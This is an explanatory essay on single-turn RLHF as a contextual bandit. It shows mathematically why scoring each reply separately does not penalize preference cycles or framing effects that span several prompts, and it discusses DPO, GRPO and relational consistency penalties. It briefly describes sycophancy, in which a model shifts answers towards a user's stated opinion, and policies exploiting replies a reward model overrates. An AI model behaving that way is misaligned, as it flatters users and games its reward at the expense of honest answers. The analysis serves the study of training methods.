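# Single-turn RLHF as a contextual bandit, and the preference inconsistencies it cannot penalize

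## What is single-turn RLHF, and when are a model's preferences inconsistent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce behaviour that people judge to be good. Chatbot developers apply it after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage the model can continue a document, but the most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer. RLHF shifts the model towards replies that score well on a measure fitted to human judgments.

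Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to 2017 work in which people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

RLHF usually scores each reply by itself, but consistency is a property of several choices taken together. A model that picks tea over coffee is inconsistent only if that choice conflicts with others it makes. Whether training on single replies can correct such a conflict depends on exactly what the training rewards.

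### From human comparisons to a trained policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible reply $y$. The model's policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is this assignment of probabilities to replies.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the three steps used to train InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is called the reference model, and the later steps start from it. Next, the team sampled between four and nine replies to the same prompt and had a contractor rank them, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the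 time, so the comparisons contain a good deal of noise.

These pairs serve to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and gives out one number, $r(x,y)$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices people make:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

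The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the observed choice. This loss is about 0.13 if the winning reply leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two.

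Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, and Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, notes that the added amount can vary with the prompt. Since people compare replies to the same prompt, their comparisons do not determine whether a reply to one prompt is better than a reply to another. Because each reply has a single score, the scores rank the replies to a prompt in one order (with possible ties), even if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

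In the last step the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise this quantity:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from a dataset $D$ and the policy's replies to them. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. If the policy makes a reply ten times as probable as the reference model does, that reply loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points. Averaged over replies, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained on the score alone could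 end up with replies that the reward model overrates. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, where it started.

The adjustment itself follows the policy gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the bracketed term from the previous formula, the score minus the penalty, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the usual $R$ for a reply to this prompt. If the baseline is 1.0, a reply with $R = 1.8$ becomes more probable, with a weight of 0.8, and a reply with $R = 0.4$ becomes less probable, with a weight of 0.6. InstructGPT used a variant called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move on one batch of replies.

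Later algorithms change the details. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes group relative policy optimization, which draws a group of replies to the same prompt, often about eight, and uses their average score as the baseline. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the human comparisons. Each training example is still one prompt with a better and a worse reply.

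### One prompt, one reply, one episode

Reinforcement learning in general deals with sequences of decisions. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. In the definition that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give, such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$, and its return is the sum of its rewards:

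$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which these rewards are summed.

The transition function matters most here. In Lambert's example, a thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Switching the heater on at 65°F earns nothing immediately, but it warms the room, which leads to points later. A learning algorithm therefore has to trace a reward back to an action taken several steps earlier, a problem called credit assignment.

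A contextual bandit has no such chain. The agent sees a context, acts once and receives a reward, and the next context does not depend on what it did. ("Bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine.) Murphy's example is a system that picks advertisements. The user's current web page is the context, the advertisement is the action and a click is the reward. The system learns which advertisement suits which page, but in this model its choice does not affect the next page.

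InstructGPT was trained on this kind of problem. Ouyang and colleagues write, "The environment is a bandit environment". The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes in a reply, returns a reward and ends the episode. The next prompt comes from the dataset and doesn't depend on the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the same simplification in many RLHF methods, which treat prompts as independent of one another. The idea predates chatbots. According to Cai, earlier work on machine translation treated a full translated sentence as one action in response to one input.

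This arrangement is called "single-turn", where a turn is one message by the model. The prompt may include earlier messages between a user and an assistant, but these are part of the context, and the reward applies only to the new reply.

RLHF can also be applied to tasks with many steps. In the control tasks where it began, Kaufmann and colleagues explain, the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so the reward model can learn about each action from a comparison between two trajectories. For a language model, the multi-step counterpart is a conversation or a task in which the model uses tools such as a search engine. Murphy points out that, unlike in the single-turn case, an action's effect on the environment is usually unknown in advance, the reward may come late, and some actions cannot be undone. A developer can score such a trajectory as a whole.

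### Why counting tokens as steps does not lengthen the episode

One can also describe single-turn RLHF as a multi-step problem, because a reply of 500 tokens is the product of 500 choices, each of which affects the ones after it. Here the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls this token-level view a Markov decision process and the completion-level view, in which the whole reply is one action, a contextual bandit.

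Both views have the same objective. In the token-level version the reward model's score arrives only with the special token that ends the reply, because the reward model evaluates complete replies. The penalty for leaving the reference model applies at each token. But the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

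Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the token-level rewards add up to the reply-level reward. Lambert reports that this is the usual choice of $\gamma$.

The choice between the two views affects learning. An algorithm that works token by token can try to estimate which part of a long reply led to the score. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a technique that uses the reward model's internal attention weights to spread the final score over individual tokens. This moves credit around within the reply, but the episode still starts with the prompt and ends with the reply's last token. The same is true of models that reason at length before they answer, because the reasoning lengthens the reply and the reward still comes at its end.

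### Preferences as reliable choices

So far, "preference" has meant a preference held by the people who compare replies. A trained model prefers A to B, in the sense used here, if it reliably chooses A when a prompt offers both. This definition is behavioural, so it does not depend on whether a language model wants anything.

The word "reliably" matters because a policy is a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 times whether it would take A or B, listing A first in half of the prompts. If the model picks A 95 times, it prefers A, but if it picks A 52 times, the experiment has found no clear preference. A model that always picks the option listed first has a strong habit about position but no preference between A and B, and it would choose A 50 times.

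A preference in this sense also differs from the reward model's score. The reward model scores a whole piece of text, including its tone, length and reasons, and the penalty and earlier training shape the policy along with that score. Finding out what a model prefers therefore requires offering it choices.

An agent's preferences are cyclic if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example in which you choose between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. You can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when you can't taste a difference you choose the cup with less sugar. You can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you choose three because you have a sweet tooth. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each choice is reasonable on its own, so someone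 who saw only one of them would have no reason to object. Finding the same pattern in a language model would take three prompts, one for each pair.

Framing dependence means choosing differently between the same options when only the description changes. A shopper might choose a pack of minced beef over a pack of chicken when the beef's label reads "80% lean", but choose the chicken when it reads "20% fat". To test a model for this, an experimenter must use descriptions that are equivalent. If the second label also disclosed that the beef was a day older, changing the choice would be reasonable.

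### A money pump in three trades

The money pump is the traditional argument that a preference cycle is bad for the agent who has it. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Gustafsson retells the first published example, from 1955. A university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean can also offer you an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500. But you prefer C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The dean charges $20 for every exchange.

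| Trade | You hand back | You receive | Your reason | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Much higher salary | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

After three trades, you have the contract you started with and $60 less. The dean can then start again, because with the same preferences you would accept the same trades.

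A seller can exploit framing dependence in the same way with only two items. Suppose the shopper would pay ten cents to swap chicken for "80% lean" beef, and another ten cents to swap "20% fat" beef for chicken. A seller who controls the label can then collect twenty cents each time the shopper swaps chicken for beef and back.

In the money pump, you judge each trade as if it were the only one you would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. Philosophers dispute how much the pump proves, since someone who foresaw all three offers might refuse the first.

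### Where an inconsistency can lie

A language model can receive the dean's offers in more than one way, and the differences matter for training. Suppose a model has the professor's cyclic preferences.

An experimenter might give the model the three choices in separate prompts with no shared context. The model then cannot see its other answers, and the cycle exists only across the answers the experimenter has recorded. No contract changes hands, and nobody loses money.

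If the dean instead makes the three offers one after another in a single chat, the inconsistency is between turns of that chat. Each trade changes what the model holds when the next offer arrives, and by the third offer the model can read the two earlier trades in the text. The $60 is a real loss within that conversation.

Or the offers might come on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each in a new chat, while the model manages an account that carries the contract and the money over from day to day. Each chat then contains one reasonable trade, and the inconsistency is between conversations. The loss shows only in the account, so nothing in the model's context shows the pattern unless someone gives the model access to the account's records.

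In single-turn RLHF, an episode is one reply, so all three versions of the cycle span several episodes. If a developer extends the episode to a whole conversation, the trades in the single chat fit within one episode, but the three separate prompts and the three daily chats still span several.

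## Why does an inconsistency between two prompts receive no gradient of its own?

When a cycle of choices spans three prompts, single-turn RLHF scores each choice in a separate episode. The objective is a sum over prompts in which no term combines the three scores, so it does not penalize the cycle itself.

### One term per prompt

Let $D(x)$ be the share of training prompts that are $x$. The objective $J$, expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, then becomes

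$$J(\pi) = \sum_x D(x)\,J_x(\pi), \qquad J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum in $J_x$ is the average reward for replies to $x$. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model on $x$. The reward function and the reference model stay fixed while the policy trains, so $J_x$ depends on the policy only through its replies to $x$.

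Now suppose a developer could set the policy's probabilities for each prompt freely, as if the model were an enormous table with a row for every prompt and a column for every reply. (A real model computes all the rows from one set of weights, so a change to one row usually disturbs others.) The probabilities in a row must add up to one, but this constraint also stays within the row. The slope of $J$ with respect to one entry of the table is

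$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)} = D(x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \right]$$

Only one prompt appears in this formula. Changing an entry in the row for another prompt $x'$ leaves the slope as it was, which means that the mixed second derivative is zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)\; \partial \pi(y' \mid x')} = 0 \quad \text{for } x \neq x'$$

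A mixed second derivative measures how much the effect of changing one thing depends on the state of another. It is zero for a grocery bill without discounts, because an extra loaf costs the same however many apples are in the basket. The value of a pair of shoes has a nonzero mixed derivative, because a left shoe is worth far more to someone who has the matching right shoe.

Choosing C over A is inconsistent only if the model also chooses A over B and B over C. In the RLHF objective, however, the benefit of changing the answer about C and A doesn't depend on how the model answers the other two prompts.

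### The best policy for a single prompt

Because the sum splits, one can find the best policy by maximizing each $J_x$ separately. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation for a policy that can take any form, like the table above. It starts by defining a candidate policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

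The candidate multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting this expression for the reward into $J_x$ leaves

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

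The first part does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the candidate $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy for the prompt. Developers don't compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. They approach it by gradient steps instead.

For two replies to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ drops out of the ratio:

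$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The odds after training depend on the odds before training and on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. With $\beta = 0.5$, scoring one point higher than the other response multiplies a response's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

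### One cycle under three sets of rewards

Take three prompts that offer A or B, B or C, and C or A, and let each reply be just the name of the chosen option. The reference model picks A on the first prompt, B on the second and C on the third, each with probability 0.70, so its more probable answers form a cycle. The odds of the cyclic choice are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, on every prompt. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the optimum gives these results:

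| Rewards | A over B | B over C | C over A | More probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Cycle |
| Tied on every prompt | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Cycle |
| 1 for the cyclic choice, 0 for the other | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 | Stronger cycle |
| 1 for choosing A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.24 | Ranking A, B, C |

Tied rewards multiply the odds by one, so the odds stay the same. The penalty even discourages ending the cycle. Moving the third answer's probability to 50% would be enough to end it, but would add about 0.04 points of penalty without increasing the reward.

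In the next row the odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2, a probability of 0.945. If someone asks each question once, the chance that the three answers form a cycle rises from 37% to 84%. A reward model can produce such scores. It must rank the replies to any one prompt in a single order, but the reply "A" to the first prompt and the reply "A" to the third are different inputs with separate scores. The fitting procedure does not require the three orders to agree.

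The last row uses rewards that follow the ranking A, B, C. Choosing C over A now loses a point, which divides the odds of that choice by 7.4 and lowers its probability to 0.24. The cycle breaks, but only because that one answer was penalized. We can check this with a reference model that picks B over A with probability 0.70 and gives the same other two answers as before. Its answers fit the ranking B, C, A, so they contain no cycle. Training on the same rewards still lowers the probability of choosing C over A from 0.70 to 0.24.

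Part of the inconsistency survives training even though these rewards are consistent. If the model's choice probabilities came from a single scale of values through the Bradley–Terry formula, each log-odds would be the difference between two values, and the log-odds around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) would sum to zero. For the reference model, they sum to about 2.5. Training adds the reward difference divided by $\beta$ to each log-odds. The reward differences here are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which sum to zero, so the total is still about 2.5 after training. One answer has reversed, but the probabilities are no closer to fitting a single scale.

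### What the phrase means exactly

RLHF as described here has a pointwise objective, which is a sum of scores that each depend on one prompt and its reply. An inconsistency between prompts gets no gradient of its own, meaning that the slope for each answer is the same whether or not that answer conflicts with answers to other prompts.

Two policies can therefore have the same objective value even though only one is consistent. Suppose the reference model gives both options equal probability on all three prompts, and the rewards are tied. One policy chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.9. Another differs only on the third prompt, where it chooses A over C with probability 0.9. The first policy's preferences form a cycle and the second's form a ranking, but both policies have the same expected reward and the same penalty.

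Although an inconsistency receives no gradient of its own, the answers in a cycle can. In the last row of the table all three answers received one, and the cycle disappeared. If the rewards on every prompt come from one sensible ranking and are large enough relative to $\beta$, training will remove every cycle that contradicts the ranking. A trained model also need not be inconsistent, because the derivation treats the rows of the table as independent, while a real model's shared weights connect them.

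It also applies only to separate prompts. If one prompt asks for all three choices, the reply contains the whole cycle, and a reward model can penalize it. The rewards must also stay fixed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), describes a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on outputs from the current policy. In that variant, replies to one prompt could affect later rewards for another, although the sum still splits by prompt within each round.

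### Constants that cancel

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, so human comparisons cannot determine a constant $c(x)$ added to all of a prompt's scores. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such constants, and they prove that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy. The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$, so it cancels.

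The constant also drops out of direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reward is replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which differs from it by $\beta \log Z(x)$. This difference is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the subtraction. Each family of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of this form. The requirement that probabilities sum to one determines which member it is, without using any human judgment about how prompts compare.

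GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average score. Reply $i$ in the group has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the reply's probability. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 101, 102 and 103. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers to each mathematics question and computed the mean and standard deviation within that group. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula for open-ended writing, with four replies per prompt. As Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the advantage depends only on how a reply compares with others for the same prompt, so developers often draw many more samples per prompt than they would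 for PPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of a prompt's rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) proves, for a version of GRPO that scores individual reasoning steps, that multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 therefore have the same effect as 1, 2 and 3, even though the differences between them are ten times as large. The closed-form optimum does depend on scale, since doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

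PPO is less tidy. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, first show that the plain policy gradient, with the average reward as its baseline, comes down to differences between pairs of replies to the same prompt. Leaving out the penalty, it is

$$\nabla J_x = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\right]$$

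In practice, PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and that network must also learn the constant added to each prompt's rewards. Wu and colleagues point out that two reward models that encode the same human preferences can therefore lead PPO to different policies.

This sensitivity does not make PPO compare prompts. Cai shows that a constant shared by all replies to a prompt contributes nothing to the gradient on average, because the replies' probabilities always sum to one. The constant can still make individual updates noisier, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that this noise can make learning unstable. The human comparisons do not determine the constant, so any difference it makes to PPO's result is an artefact of the procedure.

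The constants of real reward models may, however, be far from arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by pooling replies to 378 prompts and keeping the 30% that a reward model scored highest. People had rated the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected replies averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, against 2.83 for a random selection. The study then subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separately generated replies. This kept every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected replies for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise comparisons, which leave the constants undetermined.

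Reward models evidently learn something about how prompts compare, even when their loss does not require it. Developers can also train them to make this comparison. In a further experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average human rating for each prompt, and the selections improved. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes asking people to compare replies to different prompts, which Bradley–Terry theory allows. Such comparisons would constrain the constants relative to one another, and the paper argues that they also improve the data because the replies tend to differ more in quality.

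None of this reaches the policy as a comparison between prompts. Better data may make the score differences between answers to the same prompt more accurate, and those differences do affect training. But even if a reward model scored answers to different prompts perfectly relative to one another, that comparison would cancel out of the optimum, the DPO loss and GRPO's advantages.

### Scoring several replies together

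Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models come from this way of specifying behaviour. They write the usual reinforcement learning objective as

$$\max_\theta \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathrm{REWARD}(x, \hat{y})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for its policy. They leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the penalty also splits by prompt, so including it would not affect their argument. Imitation of written examples is pointwise too, since it maximizes a sum of terms $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, one for each example.

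Against these objectives they set a consistency function $\phi$, which takes in several prompts together with the model's replies to all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\, \ldots,\, y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\left[\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n,\, y_1, \ldots, y_n)\right]$$

In its simplest form, $\phi$ is 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they are not. A developer defines it using one relation between prompts, such as being two wordings of the same question, and another that the replies should satisfy, such as having the same meaning. Adding the expectation of $\phi$ to the ordinary objective with a weight $\lambda$ creates a relational penalty, a training term that scores replies to two or more prompts jointly.

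The main example is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards an opinion the user has expressed. Each answer may look coherent by itself, and the shift becomes visible only when someone compares answers to users with different opinions. This argument is weaker for factual questions, because a grader who knows the truth can mark a sycophantic answer wrong without any comparison. It is much stronger where no single answer is wrong. A grader with no view on whether C is better than A has no grounds for marking down either choice, and can see a problem only by also looking at the model's answers on A versus B and B versus C.

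The three-prompt example shows what $\phi$ would add. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and let $\phi$ be −1 whenever the three answers form a cycle in either direction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = -p_1 p_2 p_3 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial p_3} = 1 - p_1 - p_2$$

With all three probabilities at 0.70, the slope for the third answer is −0.4, so training would make C over A less likely. If the model instead chose B over A with probability 0.70, $p_1$ would be 0.30 and the slope would be zero. If it chose B over A with probability 0.90, the slope would be +0.2, and training would make C over A more likely. The mixed second derivative between the first and third answers is −1, whereas it is zero for the RLHF objective.

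At the starting point the slope is −0.4 for all three answers, so $\phi$ discourages the cycle but gives no reason to change one choice before another. Any ranking of A, B and C would satisfy $\phi$, including one that everybody considers wrong. This is one reason to combine it with ordinary rewards, as Pres and colleagues recommend. GRPO can also work across prompts. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) forms GRPO's groups from equivalent prompts and rewards stable information content.

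Pres and colleagues concede that pointwise training alone might make a model consistent if the process behind the data is regular, the model is expressive enough and the training examples cover enough cases. They doubt that the coverage is sufficient, since developers have used up much of the easily available text while sycophancy and factual contradictions persist. The zero mixed derivative cannot settle whether pointwise training would suffice, because it describes a table whose rows are updated independently. Any consistency that pointwise training produced would have to come from weights that the rows share.

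## When does scoring replies one by one leave an inconsistency in place, teach it or remove it?

Single-turn RLHF scores each answer separately, so it never scores a conflict between two answers. The scores can be too close together to change either answer, which leaves the conflict in place. They can also push the answers further apart, or remove the conflict if they happen to follow one ranking or one set of facts.

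### How large a reward difference must be

Suppose the reference model usually chooses C when a prompt $x$ offers C or A. By the formula for the optimum, training reverses this choice only if the reward for A exceeds the reward for C by more than

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a reference model that chooses C 70% of the time needs a reward difference of 0.42 points, and one that chooses C 95% of the time needs 1.47 points. With $\beta = 0.05$, the required differences are a tenth as large. A small reward difference therefore leaves a strong preference in place, especially when the penalty is heavy.

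Scores often differ little on questions of taste, because a rater with no preference between tea and coffee will give about the same score to a reply that picks tea and an equally polite one that picks coffee.

A conflict also stays in place if the prompts that reveal it never occur in training. The slope for each answer contains the factor $D(x)$, which is zero for an absent prompt, so that prompt's row in the table model never changes. Absent prompts are hard to avoid because a hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be worded in many ways.

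### Must a next-word predictor have cyclic preferences?

The penalty can preserve a preference cycle only if the reference model has one. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models cannot avoid such cycles, because a model that predicts text picks the most likely answer to a question about its preferences, and likelihood does not behave like value.

In his example, the model spreads its probability over four rankings of three actions. When a prompt offers two of the actions, the model chooses each one with the total probability of the rankings that place it above the other.

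| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Most probable answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

Every ranking is consistent, but a model that always gives its most probable answer chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes form a cycle although each voter ranks the options consistently. A language model could learn such probabilities from many writers who disagree with one another but never contradict themselves.

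Chatbots usually sample their answers according to the probabilities. Goldstein considers this worse, since a model with only two rankings can then follow one on two prompts and the other on the third. With the probabilities in the table, three sampled answers form a cycle 28% of the time. But this is a weaker kind of failure, because even a model that has no preferences and flips a coin on every prompt produces a cycle 25% of the time.

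The example shows that cycles are possible. Goldstein also claims that they are guaranteed once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings, but this does not follow. If all six rankings are equally likely, the model chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time and there is no cycle. A model that does have preferences can also be uncertain without having a cycle. If the choice probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula with values of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, the model chooses A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% of the time and A over C 73% of the time, so its choices are uncertain but still follow the ranking A, B, C. Goldstein leaves open how widespread cycles are, because the rankings to which a model gives weight may largely agree.

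The argument also assumes that a model's answers to different questions all derive from one set of probabilities over rankings. Real models do not always connect related questions this way. For example, some models that have learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space cannot answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Goldstein treats such failures as irrational in themselves, so he concludes that a model must be irrational in either its probabilities or its choices.

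His other assumption is that the probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1. He defends it by pointing out that varied text is best predicted with intermediate probabilities, and he dismisses RLHF as irrelevant in a footnote. This is the weakest part of the argument for a model after RLHF, because RLHF rewards high-scoring replies whether or not they match the variety of human text. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead multiplies a reply's odds by about 22,000. If choosing A scores one point more than choosing C, the 60% chance of choosing C in the table falls below 0.01%. The argument is still strong where the rewards are nearly tied.

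Goldstein also exempts questions asked in a single conversation, where the model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit.

### Biases that precede RLHF

Goldstein's probabilities are hypothetical. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where models' actual choice biases come from. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instruction data, which consist of written tasks with good answers. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 biases.

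Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt that contains a biasing element. To test anchoring, for example, the researchers asked the model what share of a budget it would allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means the biasing element made no systematic difference. Many of these biases, including the framing effect, are inconsistencies between prompts in the sense used here.

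Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a group's members are closer to one another than to outsiders. The score was 0.104 for groups with the same pretraining, 0.028 for groups with the same instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore mattered more, although at 0.104 the groups were still loose and overlapped a lot. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

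Fine-tuning still strongly affected the size of some biases. One test measures how much a believable conclusion increases a model's acceptance of an invalid argument. OLMo scored 0.00 on it before its original fine-tuning and 0.53 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates latent tendencies, which fine-tuning then brings out.

The experiment did not include RLHF, but it concerns the two stages that produce RLHF's reference model. Biases from either stage are present when RLHF begins, and the penalty discourages moving away from them.

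### Rewards that depend on the wording

RLHF can also create an inconsistency that the reference model did not have. Suppose the reference model recommends beef and chicken with equal probability, regardless of how the label describes the beef. The reward model scores recommending beef half a point higher than recommending chicken when the label reads "80% lean", and half a point lower when the label reads "20% fat". With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy recommends beef 73% of the time under the first label and 27% under the second. Both changes raise the expected reward, so training teaches the model to change its recommendation with the framing.

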